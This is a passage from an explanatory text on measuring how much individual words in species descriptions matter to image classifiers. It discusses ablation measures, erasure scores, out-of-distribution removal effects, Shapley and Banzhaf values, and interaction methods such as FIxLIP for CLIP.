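3. Measure the drops of these five words on the second half, with bootstrap intervals.
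4. On the second half, also measure the drops of random words from the same article with similar tf-idf values.
5. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the results.
6. Do all of this again for several networks trained from different random starting weights.

Step 3 removes the exaggeration, because luck on the first half doesn't carry over to the second, but it leaves only 15 bobolinks for each measurement. The random words in step 4 show how large a drop to expect from deleting any word of that size, including any harm from giving the network an unusual input. Step 6 covers variation between networks. If "purplish" is in the top five for only one of five networks, the result reflects that network rather than how such classifiers use the article.

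Janitza and colleagues used a stricter control that would also suit class documents. In a dataset on RNA editing in plants, they added a shuffled copy of each of the 43 input variables and checked whether the originals scored higher than the copies. For bird articles, a researcher could add decoy words to the vocabulary before training. Each decoy would have a real word's counts, shuffled across the 200 species, so it would be as rare as the real word but carry no information about any bird. If "variable" scored no higher than decoys of the same rarity, that would support Ba and colleagues' guess that it ranked high because it was rare.

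### Measures that pick up smaller changes

Removing a word can change the classifier's scores without changing accuracy or PR-AUC. Accuracy can change only when a different article gets the highest score for some image, and PR-AUC can change only when images change order in the ranking for a class. Measures that use the scores themselves can detect smaller changes.

One measure is the score margin, which is an image's score with its own article minus its score with the best rival. In the example, the bobolinks have margins of 0.8 and 0.5. If removing a word lowered each bobolink's score with its own article by 0.4, the margins would shrink to 0.4 and 0.1, while accuracy would stay at 2 out of 2. The margin can also keep falling after the classifier gets an image wrong.

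However, the average drop in margin is just the average fall in the bobolinks' own scores. Deleting a word from the bobolink's article doesn't change the rivals' scores, so they cancel out when the new margin is subtracted from the old one. The result is the same whether the rivals are close or far behind.

Another finer measure comes from Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, who deleted words from film reviews and other texts. Let S = −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the correct label. S is 0 when the model is certain of the right answer and grows as P falls. The erasure score of a word is the relative change in S, averaged over the examples that contain it:

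importance = average of (S without the word − S with the word) / S with the word.

The formula printed in the paper reverses the subtraction. With that formula no word could score above 1, but the paper lists scores as high as 104. The version here fits those scores and the paper's statement that a negative score means the model does better without the word.

Dividing by S has a large effect when the model is already confident. If deleting a word lowers P from 0.9 to 0.5, S rises from 0.105 to 0.693 and the erasure score is 5.6. If P falls by the same factor, from 0.09 to 0.05, the erasure score is only 0.24. This makes it hard to compare scores across models. For the word "masterpiece", Li and colleagues report a score of 104 for their most accurate network and 3.3 for their least accurate one. They conclude that the better network is more sensitive to words that express an opinion. That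 may be true, but if the better network was also more confident, part of the gap could come from dividing by S. The plain difference in S avoids this problem.

The erasure score is calculated from probabilities, so a bird classifier's scores must first be converted. A common method makes each species' probability proportional to e raised to its score. If the best rival is the only other candidate in the example, removing A lowers the first bobolink's probability from 0.69 to 0.45 and the second's from 0.62 to 0.38. The average erasure score is then 1.10.

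### Which measures need labelled photographs

All the measures so far require photographs that someone has identified as bobolinks. PR-AUC and ROC-AUC also require photographs known to show other birds.

A measure without labels is possible if it compares the classifier with itself. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that 26 methods for explaining models all work by removing parts of the input, and that they differ in how they remove a part, which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarise the result. Some of them measure how far the model's output moves from its output on the full input, whether or not either output is correct. For a bird article, this could be the average size of the change in score over any collection of bird photographs. The table compares the measures on the six-image example:

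| Measure | Removing A | Removing B | Labels required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in average precision | 0 | 0.33 | bobolinks and other birds |
| Drop in ROC-AUC | 0 | 0.25 | bobolinks and other birds |
| Drop in per-class accuracy | 100 points | 0 | bobolinks |
| Drop in average margin | 1.0 | 0 | bobolinks |
| Erasure score | 1.10 | 0 | bobolinks |
| Average size of change in score | 1.0 | 0.4 | none |

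The last measure would work even for a species that nobody has photographed. But it only shows that a word influences the classifier, so a word that makes the classifier less accurate can score as high as one that helps.

### Words whose removal helps

Words with a negative sensitivity, like "rice" in the earlier four-word example, can help explain a classifier's mistakes. Li and colleagues used them this way. One review called a film "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", and removing "bonehead" moved the model closer to the correct label, strongly positive. In other cases, a positive word appeared in an ironic remark, or a word such as "shame" described the plot rather than the reviewer's opinion.

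A tf-idf vector does not capture context, so removing "red" from a bird article could similarly raise PR-AUC if the article says that the species lacks the red crown of its relatives.

Negative sensitivities can also help estimate the noise. If no word misled the classifier, every negative sensitivity would be due to chance, and words that don't matter should produce positive values of similar size. A top word with a drop of 0.03 isn't convincing if other words in the same article have sensitivities of −0.03. The comparison is only rough, because some words do mislead the classifier and a PR-AUC of 0.10 can rise much further than it can fall.

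With per-class accuracy, a word can have a negative sensitivity even if removing it doesn't improve the classifier overall. Suppose that removing a word raises the bobolink score of every image by 1.0. Bobolink accuracy can only rise or stay the same, because images already classified correctly as bobolinks will stay that way. But some cowbirds may now be misclassified as bobolinks. Those errors lower the accuracy of the cowbird class, so the study will miss them unless it also checks the other species.

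## What removing a word does to the input

Deleting a word can lower performance in two ways, and word sensitivity measures their combined effect. The classifier loses the information the word carried, and it also has to process an altered text. If that text is unlike anything in its training data (an out-of-distribution input), the output may be arbitrary.

The second effect is easiest to see in images. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, present a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels as showing a tumour. Blanking out parts of the scan away from the tumour changes the label to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. An ablation analysis would count those parts as evidence for a tumour, but the classifier may only be reacting to the blanks.

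### Ways to remove a word

Setting a word's tf-idf entry to 0 is a mild edit because it produces the vector the article would have had without that word. Only the rescaling afterwards moves the vector slightly away from what a real article would produce.

A text network that reads whole sentences, like CLIP's, offers more options. It represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, and updates that list using the other words in the sentence, a step known as attention. A researcher can interfere at either point, or edit the text itself. Take the sentence "The male has a black breast":

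| Way to remove "black" | What the network processes | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the word | "The male has a breast" | A shorter text, with the later words one position earlier |
| Mask it | The sentence with a special marker instead of "black" | A sign that something is missing |
| Blank its embedding | The sentence with a list of zeros instead of the word's numbers | A value that no real word has |
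| Switch off attention to it | The sentence, but no other word can draw on "black" | A gap in the word positions |
| Fill in likely words | Versions with "white", "spotted" and so on, with the outputs averaged | Information from the inserted words |
| Use a neutral word | "The male has a coloured breast" | A vaguer description |
| Use a wrong word | "The male has a crimson breast" | A false description |

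A 0 in a tf-idf vector means that the word is absent, and the network was trained on thousands of such zeros. An embedding made of zeros has no such meaning, because no word had one in training. Deleting a word can also change what a sentence says, as when removing "not" turns "not red below" into "red below".

Replacing a word with a wrong one measures more than the effect of losing the original word. Suppose a bobolink photograph scores 2.5 with the original sentence, 2.1 with "black" removed, and 1.4 with "black" replaced by "crimson". Removing "black" lowers the score by 0.4. The further drop of 0.7 is the network's reaction to "crimson", which a network that had learned nothing about "black" could also show. Substituting a wrong word is a good test of whether a classifier can tell a true description from a false one, but the size of the drop doesn't measure how much the classifier relies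 on the original word.

It is usually impossible to check which method comes closest to true absence, because a sentence with a word missing is just a different sentence. Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, were able to check this with models that answer questions about an image, because these models can also run without one. For 100 questions to Qwen3-VL-4B, they removed the whole image in six ways and compared the answer probabilities with those from a text-only run, using KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Switching off attention gave a divergence of 0.37, an average embedding gave 1.38, and a padding marker gave 1.45. Replacing the image with a black, blurred or grey one gave between 2.72 and 3.27.

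So even the best method didn't reproduce true absence. The choice of method also changed the average bias score that Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues calculated, from −0.33 to −0.61, but it hardly changed how the questions ranked (the rank correlations with the attention method were all above 0.94). That is some reason to trust an order of importance more than the sizes of the drops, but the evidence comes from a single model, and the researchers ranked questions rather than words.

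### The linear case

With tf-idf vectors, it is possible to work out exactly what the deletion and the rescaling do if the text network is linear. The weight vector is then w = Ft, where F is a matrix with one column per word. Write F_j for the column of word j and t_j for its tf-idf entry. The score of an image x is a sum with one term per word:

s(x) = t₁ F₁ · g(x) + t₂ F₂ · g(x) + …

Setting t_j to 0 removes one term. Rescaling multiplies all the others by a = ‖t‖ / ‖t′‖, which is greater than 1, so the new score is

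a (s(x) − t_j F_j · g(x)).

The factor a is the same for every image. Multiplying all the scores for one class by the same positive number can't change their order, so it can't change PR-AUC. In a linear classifier, the rescaling that Ba and colleagues added would therefore not have affected PR-AUC, the measure they used.

Rescaling can change accuracy because the scores for the other species stay the same. Suppose that after the deletion a bobolink photograph scores 2.0 with its own article and 2.1 with the bronzed cowbird's, so the classifier gets it wrong. If a is 1.12, the bobolink score rises to 2.24 and the classifier gets it right. A negative score falls instead, for example from −2.0 to −2.24, so rescaling can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

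The real text network isn't linear, since it replaces negative numbers with zero between its layers. That alone wouldn't matter here, because doubling the input would still double the output. But most networks also have biases, which are constants they add whatever the input is, so the output doesn't scale in proportion to the input. For example, suppose a small network has two inputs, and w has two entries, the first equal to the first input and the second equal to the second input minus 1. If both inputs are 2 after a deletion, then w = (2, 1). An image with g(x) = (1, 0) scores 2.0 and an image with g(x) = (0, 1.9) scores 1.9. Multiplying the inputs by 1.12 gives w = (2.24, 1.24) and scores of 2.24 and 2.36, so the second image now ranks first.

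In such a network, part of a word's sensitivity can come from the rescaling. To find out how much, a researcher could multiply the full article's vector by *a* without deleting anything and measure the change in PR-AUC. Ba and colleagues don't report this check. For most words the change would probably be very small, because *a* is so close to 1.

### Why a rare word can score high

In the linear formula, deleting word j subtracts t_j F_j · g(x) from the score. The factor t_j is the word's tf-idf entry, which is larger for rare words. The factor F_j · g(x) depends on the image and on what the network learned about the word. If two words have the same F_j · g(x) but tf-idf entries of 7 and 1, deleting the first changes the score seven times as much as deleting the second.

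Rescaling keeps the length of the vector constant, so deleting a word only rotates it. For example, an article might have 199 words with entries of 1 and one rare word with an entry of 7, a realistic ratio for the bird articles. Deleting an ordinary word would rotate the vector by 3.6 degrees, while deleting the rare word would rotate it by 26 degrees.

This may be why "variable" ranked so high. A large move in the input can improve the ranking as easily as damage it, but a list of the five largest drops includes only the moves that damaged it. Rare words would therefore appear on that list more often than common ones even if none of them mattered.

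To control for this, a researcher can compare deleting the word with a change of equal size elsewhere in the article. In the example, they could delete a random group of 49 ordinary words, whose squared entries add up to 49, the same as 7². This rotates the vector by the same angle and gives the same a. Repeating it with many random groups produces a distribution of drops to compare with the drop for the rare word. If deleting "variable" causes a larger drop than nearly all the groups do, the size of the change can't be the explanation. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because the 49 words also carry a good deal of information.

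Another option is to lower every word's entry by the same small amount, say 0.5, instead of setting it to 0. This compares what the network learned about each word per unit of input and treats rare and common words alike. But it no longer measures what the class would lose if the word were missing.

### Random starting weights

Researchers disagree about why out-of-distribution inputs are a problem. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that without retraining the model, nobody can tell whether a drop in performance comes from the lost information or from artefacts of the removal.

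Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this isn't enough. They reply that, for one trained model, replacing part of the input clearly caused the drop. A model trained on such inputs might have reacted differently, but it would have been a different model. This is a good defence of the 2015 procedure, as long as the conclusion is only about how one particular network reacts to one particular edit.

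People usually want to conclude more than that, which Hase and colleagues see as the real problem. A reader who is told that a word is important expects this to reflect what the model learned from its data. But the model learned nothing from its data about how to handle an out-of-distribution input, so its output depends largely on its random starting weights and on settings the designer chose. Hase and colleagues call such explanations "socially misaligned", meaning that what they communicate differs from what people take them to mean.

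Their example is a language model trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask marker and records how much the model's output changes. The marker never appeared in the training data, so the model's output for it is largely arbitrary. Suppose the model gives "excellent" a 95% probability of being positive. If it gives the marker 90%, the word's importance is 5 points. A copy trained from different starting weights might give the marker 20%, which makes the importance 75 points, even though both copies give "excellent" the same 95%.

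With class documents, the original article can be the unfamiliar input if it contains a word that appears in no seen class's article. Deleting that word makes the input more like the training data, but the word's measured sensitivity still results from the network's random initialisation. A gentler way of removing the word wouldn't help, but averaging the sensitivities over several retrained networks would, since these random effects should mostly cancel out.

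### Five replacement methods compared

Hase and colleagues also tested how far different removal methods take an input from the training data. They used SNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and SST-2, where it judges whether a film review is positive. For each task they trained ten copies of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They then used five methods to remove 20%, 50% or 80% of the words and word fragments at random. Every method removed the same share, so they attributed differences in accuracy to the method.

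Masking the word and switching off attention to it were the two best methods. The better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points on SNLI and 2.4 points on SST-2 with BERT, and by up to 5.5 and 4.7 points with RoBERTa. Blanking the embeddings was up to 10.5 points worse than masking for BERT on SST-2. Filling in likely words produces the most natural sentences but was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, possibly because the inserted words are themselves evidence, sometimes for the wrong answer.

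These results may not fully carry over to CLIP. BERT and RoBERTa were trained to predict masked words, so the marker appeared in their training, but CLIP's text network had no such training. Switching off attention therefore looks like the safer choice for CLIP, and it was also the best method in the test with missing images. Removing one word from a long description also changes the input far less than removing a fifth of the text, so the methods should differ less.

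As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose including ablated inputs in training. Each text appears twice in its training batch under the same label, once in full and once with only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of it left. Accuracy on ablated texts rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the removal methods almost disappeared. Across six datasets, accuracy on full texts fell by 0.7 points on average, with results ranging from a 1.5-point loss to a tiny gain.

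The importance scores changed much more. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the researchers used a random search to find the words whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Removing them lowered the ordinary model's confidence by 56 points and the retrained model's by 32. Hase and colleagues infer that out-of-distribution inputs had inflated the scores. That is plausible, but training on texts with most of the words missing may also have taught the retrained model to spread its reliance over more words. In that case, the ordinary model's larger drops partly reflected how much it relied on the removed words.

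A bird classifier could also be trained on articles about seen classes with random words removed. The sensitivities would then describe the new classifier, not the original. Words that appear in none of those articles would still have untrained weights.

### Correcting the output afterwards

Someone who can only use a finished model can't retrain it, so Sridhar and colleagues leave the model as it is and correct its output for "missingness bias". The term comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), which studied how blacking out pixels distorts the analysis of image classifiers. In the brain scan example, the bias is a general shift towards "healthy" whenever parts of the image are missing. Sridhar and colleagues measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on full and ablated inputs, again with KL divergence.

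The correction replaces z, the list of the model's scores for all m classes, with Wz + b. The matrix W and the list b are fitted so that the corrected prediction for an ablated input matches the model's prediction for the full input. With four classes, this means fitting 20 numbers, which takes a few seconds. Fitting a separate correction for each share of missing input works better than using a single one for all shares.

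The tests covered text, images and tables. In the text tests, Llama-3.1-8B answered multiple-choice medical questions in which up to 90% of the words had been replaced with "UNKWORDS". On MedQA, the correction reduced the bias from 0.16 to about 0.001, while the bias was 0.17 after retraining the model on ablated questions. On chest X-rays, the correction reduced the bias from 0.17 to 0.009, and retraining reduced it to 0.027. Part of the advantage over retraining may come from using separate corrections, since a single correction usually did worse than retraining.

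A low bias doesn't guarantee good importance scores. The measure compares only the overall frequencies of the predicted classes, so a model can get these right while misjudging individual cases. The evidence that the correction improves explanations comes from the brain scans. The only support for text is an illustration with GPT-4o-mini, in which "hematuria" (blood in the urine) gained importance in a question about a drug that can cause it. Sridhar and colleagues say that medical experts would have to confirm that this is an improvement.

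The correction's benefit to the bird classifier would depend on the performance measure. With 200 species, the correction has 40,200 numbers to fit, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that it can overfit when there are many classes. Their simpler version stretches and shifts each class's scores, which takes 400 numbers. But if the stretch is positive, the bobolink scores stay in the same order, so this version can affect accuracy but not PR-AUC. The lowest share of missing words they tested was also 10%, which is 40 words in a 400-word article rather than one.

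### Removing words before training

Another way to avoid unfamiliar inputs is to remove the information from the training data too. Hooker and colleagues built ROAR ("remove and retrain") to compare techniques that rank the pixels of an image by importance. ROAR deletes the top-ranked pixels from both the training and test images, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls, the deleted pixels contained information that the rest of the image couldn't replace. Hooker and colleagues repeated the training five times for each technique and each share of deleted pixels.

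A retrained model can learn from the deletions themselves. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, call this "class information leakage", because the shape of the deleted area can reveal the class. Similarly, if someone masked all the colour words in the bird articles, the number of markers would show which species' descriptions use many colour words. Setting a word's tf-idf entry to 0 in every article leaves no marker, so this particular leak can't occur. Another weakness, found by Song, Cha and Seo (2023) in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, is that processing an importance map can improve its ROAR score without adding any information about the model, and blurry maps tend to do well.

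Even without these flaws, as *GANMEX* (2020) points out, ROAR measures a series of retrained models, so its results reflect the dataset more than any one model. If a network trained without "black" does just as well with "dark", retraining gives "black" no importance, however much the original classifier relied on it. Retraining can also give importance to a word that has no sensitivity for a class, such as "crimson" for the bobolink, whose article doesn't contain it. Removing "crimson" from the seen species' articles could change what the network learns about plumage, and so how well it recognises bobolinks.

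The closest experiment of this kind with CLIP is by Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*. They wanted to make CLIP more resistant to adversarial images, which contain tiny changes designed to cause errors. To do this, they continued its training on ImageNet photographs with captions of about 50 words, written by another model. In some versions they removed certain types of words from the captions first. They then tested each version on 16 other datasets, using ordinary class prompts:

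| Training captions | Average accuracy, normal images | Average accuracy, adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 51.6% | 25.8% |
| Nouns only | 51.1% | 25.6% |
| No adjectives or adverbs | 51.1% | 24.3% |
| No nouns | 49.9% | 23.2% |
| No function words, such as "on" and "the" | 50.7% | 24.9% |
| Words in random order | 49.9% | 24.0% |

Nouns were the most useful type of word, though the differences were small. Removing them lowered accuracy on adversarial images by 2.6 points, and captions containing only nouns did almost as well as full ones. The effect varied by task. On a dataset of textures, whose class names are mostly adjectives, removing nouns raised accuracy on adversarial images from 14.6% to 20.8% but lowered it on normal images from 29.2% to 27.1%.

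These figures measure what the captions contributed to the extra training. CLIP had already learned from hundreds of millions of complete captions, so every version had seen nouns, which may partly explain why the differences are so small. The word types also make up different shares of a caption, so the comparison needs the same control for size as the deletion of a rare word. Since Waseda and colleagues didn't remove any words from the test prompts, their results can't show which words in a class description the finished model relies on.

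## Words that repeat or depend on each other

Suppose an article describes a bird's throat as "violet" in one sentence and "purplish" in another, and the classifier identifies the bird correctly as long as at least one of these words is present. Removing either word leaves the other, so single-word ablation gives both a sensitivity of zero, even though the classifier fails when both are missing.

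Suppose another bird has a black cap, and the classifier needs both "black" and "cap" to recognise it. Removing either word reduces performance from 1 to 0, so each has a sensitivity of 1. The two scores add up to 2, even though removing both words would reduce performance by only 1.

| Words left in the article | Performance if "violet" or "purplish" is enough | Performance if "black" and "cap" are both necessary |
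|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Only one | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the first case with a tiny network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs are 1, setting just one of them to 0 leaves the output unchanged.

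Real text classifiers behave similarly. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that deleting a single word from a text reduced accuracy only marginally. When they deleted the highest-scoring 10% of words from each text in a set of film reviews, only about two words in a typical text, and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 74.6%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the second test removed the most important words and used new classifiers.

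Replacing a word with likely alternatives, one of the removal methods in the previous section, can hide important words even when there is no synonym. In the phrase "hot air balloons", the language model that Pham and colleagues used to fill the gap predicted "hot" again with a probability of 0.9997. The text therefore hardly changes, and "hot" gets a score near zero. The score stayed near zero after they randomized the weights of the classifier's final layer, so it reflected how predictable the word was, not how the classifier used it.

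### Averaging over the other words

Single-word ablation measures a word's effect only with all the other words present. Shapley and Banzhaf values average its effect over different subsets of the other words. Both come from game theory, where they measure each player's contribution to a group's result, and here the words are the players.

Let v(T) be the classifier's performance when the article contains only the words in the set T. Adding word i changes performance by v(T with i) − v(T). The value of word i is a weighted average of this change over every set T of the other words. If the article has n words and T has t of them, the weights are

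- Shapley: 1 / (n × the number of ways to choose t words from the other n − 1)
- Banzhaf: 1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The Shapley weights give every set size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf weights treat every set equally. With two words, T is either empty or contains the other word, and both formulas give each possibility a weight of ½:

- "violet": ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.5
- "black": ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5

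"Purplish" and "cap" also get 0.5, so each pair now adds up to 1, the full effect of the two words.

The two values can differ when there are more words. Suppose an article has ten synonyms and any one of them is enough, so each matters only when the other nine are missing. Each synonym's Shapley value is 1/10, and the ten values add up to the total effect of 1, as Shapley values always do. Each synonym's Banzhaf value is 1/512, and the ten values add up to only about 0.02. In an article of 200 words, nearly all possible sets contain close to 100 words, so the Banzhaf value mostly measures a word's effect when about half the article is deleted.

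Calculating exact Shapley values for 200 words would require testing 2²⁰⁰ sets of words, which is impossible. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) estimates Shapley values for a model's overall performance by sampling. Applied to an article, this method would put the words in random order, add them one at a time, record how much each one changes performance, and average over many random orders. A thousand orders of 200 words take 200,000 tests. For the 2015 bird classifier, that is about 600 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds.

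*Explaining by Removing* calls the Shapley value the most complete summary of how a model works, but warns that it is slow to compute and can be hard for users to interpret. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that the Shapley value can credit inputs the model doesn't use because they are correlated with ones it does, which Covert and colleagues also acknowledge. This happens when the method estimates missing inputs from the remaining ones, because an unused input can then help to reconstruct a used one. Setting a tf-idf entry to 0 involves no such estimate, so a word the network doesn't use gets a Shapley value of 0, apart from any effect of rescaling the vector.

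A more basic limitation is that a reader can't tell from the value whether a word has a substitute or only has an effect together with another word. "Violet" and "black" both get 0.5, even though this is a sensible way to divide the credit.

### Measuring the interaction

The interaction between two words does distinguish the cases. It is the performance with both words, minus the performance with each word alone, plus the performance with neither:

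- "violet" and "purplish": 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1
- "black" and "cap": 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1

A negative interaction means that the words can replace each other, and a positive one means that they do more together than separately. For two words in a long article, a researcher can keep the rest of the text in place and calculate

A(full article) − A(without i) − A(without j) + A(without both).

Testing all 19,900 pairs of words in an article with 200 distinct words takes little compute for the bird classifier, but some pairs will show large interactions by chance. If each measured interaction has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest of the 19,900 will be about 0.04 even if no words interact.

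Pair tests can also miss larger groups. If the article contains "violet", "purplish" and "lilac" and any one of them is enough, removing two still leaves the third. All four terms in the formula are 1, so the interaction is 0. Testing every group of three would take another 1,313,400 tests. Shapley and Banzhaf interactions avoid this problem by averaging the pair's interaction over sets of the other words. The interaction between "violet" and "purplish" is −1 without "lilac" and 0 with it, so the average is −0.5.

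Two words can interact in performance even if the network doesn't combine them. Suppose a classifier adds up points for each word and recognises a bird when the total reaches 1. If "violet" and "purplish" are worth 1.2 points each, either is enough. If "black" and "cap" are worth 0.6 each, both are necessary. The interactions are again −1 and +1, although the classifier only adds. They come from the cut-off and would disappear if the researcher measured points instead of recognition. A positive interaction also doesn't show that the classifier has understood the phrase "black cap", because in a tf-idf vector, a black tail and a white cap would supply the same two words.

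### Removing words in groups

If a researcher suspects that some words can replace each other, the simplest solution is to remove them together. One test could remove "violet", "purplish" and "lilac". Another could remove all forms of a word, such as "stripe", "stripes" and "striped", because a tf-idf vector has a separate entry for each form unless the forms were merged beforehand. As with rare words, removing random groups of similar size provides a fair comparison.

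Removing whole sentences removes "black" and "cap" together without requiring a list of related words. With tf-idf, the researcher should delete the sentence and recalculate the vector, because setting the entries for all its words to 0 would also remove those words from every other sentence. Deleting one sentence still won't show how much the classifier relies on its information if another sentence repeats it.

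A classifier may treat words as substitutes even if a list of synonyms wouldn't group them together. "Tanager" and "purplish" could be interchangeable for a bird classifier if the tanagers in its training photographs were purplish. Li and colleagues found a similar substitution between two of the numbers used to represent words. They represented each word by 50 numbers from a standard set of word vectors called GloVe, and erased one number at a time to see which mattered for tasks such as labelling parts of speech. The 31st number dominated nearly every task. When they removed it and retrained the networks, the 26th became dominant, and performance didn't fall even after they removed both. The size of both numbers correlated with how common a word is, which may be why one could take over from the other.

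### Searching for the groups

Several methods search for the important groups automatically. A simple one is cumulative removal, which deletes words one after another without putting them back. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) deletes words in order of an importance score and checks whether accuracy falls faster than with random deletions. This is a useful way to test a ranking, but it doesn't correct one based on single-word ablation. "Violet" and "purplish" each have a sensitivity of zero, so they would rank low.

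In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) avoid this problem by repeatedly removing the least important word and retesting the rest. In the first toy case, the method might remove "violet" because the prediction doesn't change without it. "Purplish" is then indispensable, so it stays until the end. The method then adds words back, starting with the last one removed, until it has a small set that is enough for the classifier's decision. It sets those words aside and searches the rest of the text for another such set, stopping when the remaining words no longer support the decision. For one beer review, it found three separate sets, each enough for the classifier to predict a positive opinion of the aroma.

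With 200 words, one round takes 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100 tests, about as many as testing all pairs would take. The method can find groups of any size, but it requires testing texts with almost all their words missing, which are unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

The reverse approach is to find the smallest set of words whose removal stops the classifier from recognizing the class. The survey *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes an early version that Martens and Provost published in 2014. For a linear classifier, their method multiplies each word's weight by its value in the document, ranks the words by the result, and removes them from the highest down until the predicted class changes.

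For other networks, an exact search would have to try every combination of words. Li and colleagues instead trained a second network to choose which words to delete. The reward was 1 divided by the number of deleted words if the label changed and 0 otherwise, with an adjustment that favoured deleting neighbouring words together. They tested it on hotel reviews, which averaged 120 words and had separate ratings for rooms, service, value and location. The network often deleted phrases about the aspect being rated, but for one of the two classifiers it had to delete more words and sometimes removed passages about other aspects.

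The two kinds of search give opposite answers on the toy cases:

| Search | "violet" or "purplish" is enough | "black" and "cap" are both necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sets that are enough for recognition | {violet} and {purplish} | {black, cap} |
| Smallest sets whose removal breaks recognition | {violet, purplish} | {black} or {cap} |

Running both searches would therefore show which words can replace each other and which depend on each other. Carter and colleagues warn that searching for the smallest damaging removal can find artefacts, small edits that happen to confuse the network for reasons that are hard to interpret. To apply either search to a whole class, a researcher must decide what counts as broken recognition, for example a PR-AUC less than halfway from the chance level to the full article's score.

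### FIxLIP: interactions in CLIP

In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) present FIxLIP, which estimates interactions for CLIP and similar models. It explains the similarity score of one image and one text. The players are the text's tokens (words or word fragments) and the square patches into which the model divides the image. The smallest CLIP model they tested uses 7 × 7 = 49 patches.

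1. Choose a probability p, such as 0.7.
2. Make many masked versions of the image, keeping each patch with probability p and replacing the others with zeros.
3. Make many masked versions of the text in the same way, by switching off attention to the tokens that aren't kept.
4. Run each masked image through the image network and each masked text through the text network.
5. Calculate the similarity of every masked image with every masked text.
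6. Find the numbers that best reproduce these similarities as a constant, plus an effect for each token or patch that is present, plus an effect for each pair that is present.

Step 6 uses least squares, which minimises the average squared error of the reproduced scores. Masks that are more likely under p affect the fit more because they appear more often in the sample.

Step 5 makes the method efficient because 2,000 runs of the networks, on a thousand masked images and a thousand masked texts, give a million similarity scores. Baniecki and colleagues found that this made running the model more than 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster.

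The average fraction of the input that remains is p, so 70% remains on average when p = 0.7. When p = 0.5, all masks are equally likely. Baniecki and colleagues prefer higher values of p because heavy masking can make an image unrecognisable or a caption ambiguous.

The toy cases show what the fitted numbers mean. "Violet" and "purplish" each get an effect of 1 and their pair gets −1, while "black" and "cap" each get 0 and their pair gets +1. Baniecki and colleagues also prove a formula that turns the result into one score per token. It adds p times the sum of a token's pair effects to its own effect:

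| p | Score for "violet" | Score for "black" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 0 + 0.7 = 0.7 |
| close to 1 | close to 0 | close to 1 |

With p = 0.5, these are the ordinary Banzhaf values. As p approaches 1, they approach the results of single-word ablation, because nearly every other word is present. Raising p keeps the inputs realistic, but the single-word scores again miss the importance of words that have synonyms in the text. The pair effects still show this redundancy.

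### How well FIxLIP works

Baniecki and colleagues tested FIxLIP on 1,000 captioned photographs of everyday scenes from MS COCO. They used each explanation to choose which patches and words to delete to lower the similarity most, and which to keep to preserve it, then ran CLIP on what remained. FIxLIP's explanations led to better choices than those from three existing methods, and also identified tokens whose deletion raised the similarity. The setting p = 0.7 worked best when less than half the input was missing, and p = 0.3 when more than half was. The test used the 1,000 pairs that the models scored as most similar, so it provides little evidence about captions that CLIP matches poorly.

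A second test used images from ImageNet. The researchers combined four photographs into a grid and wrote a text naming one to four of the objects. A good explanation should link "banana" positively to the patches showing the banana and not to those showing the cat. The score is the share of the total interaction strength that has the correct sign, and guessing gives 0.25:

| Method | Text names one object | Text names four objects |
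|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.37 |
| Banzhaf values | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| FIxLIP, four versions | 0.78–0.83 | 0.81–0.86 |
| XCLIP | 0.73 | 0.92 |

XCLIP estimates effects only for pairs of one word and one image patch. Shapley and Banzhaf values did poorly with four objects because a single score per token can't express which word belongs to which part of the image. The test therefore fairly demonstrates why pairs are useful, but its outcome was largely predictable. It also covers only links between words and patches. XCLIP did best on it, but can't show that "violet" and "purplish" are substitutes because it doesn't estimate effects for pairs of words. FIxLIP does, but neither test checks those effects separately.

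FIxLIP is also limited to pairs, and their number grows quickly. In a CLIP model, 196 image patches and 30 text tokens form 25,425 pairs. Baniecki and colleagues therefore calculate single scores first and, by default, keep only the 72 highest-scoring patches and tokens, which leaves 2,556 pairs. This shortcut could discard a large group of synonyms, since each has a low score on its own.

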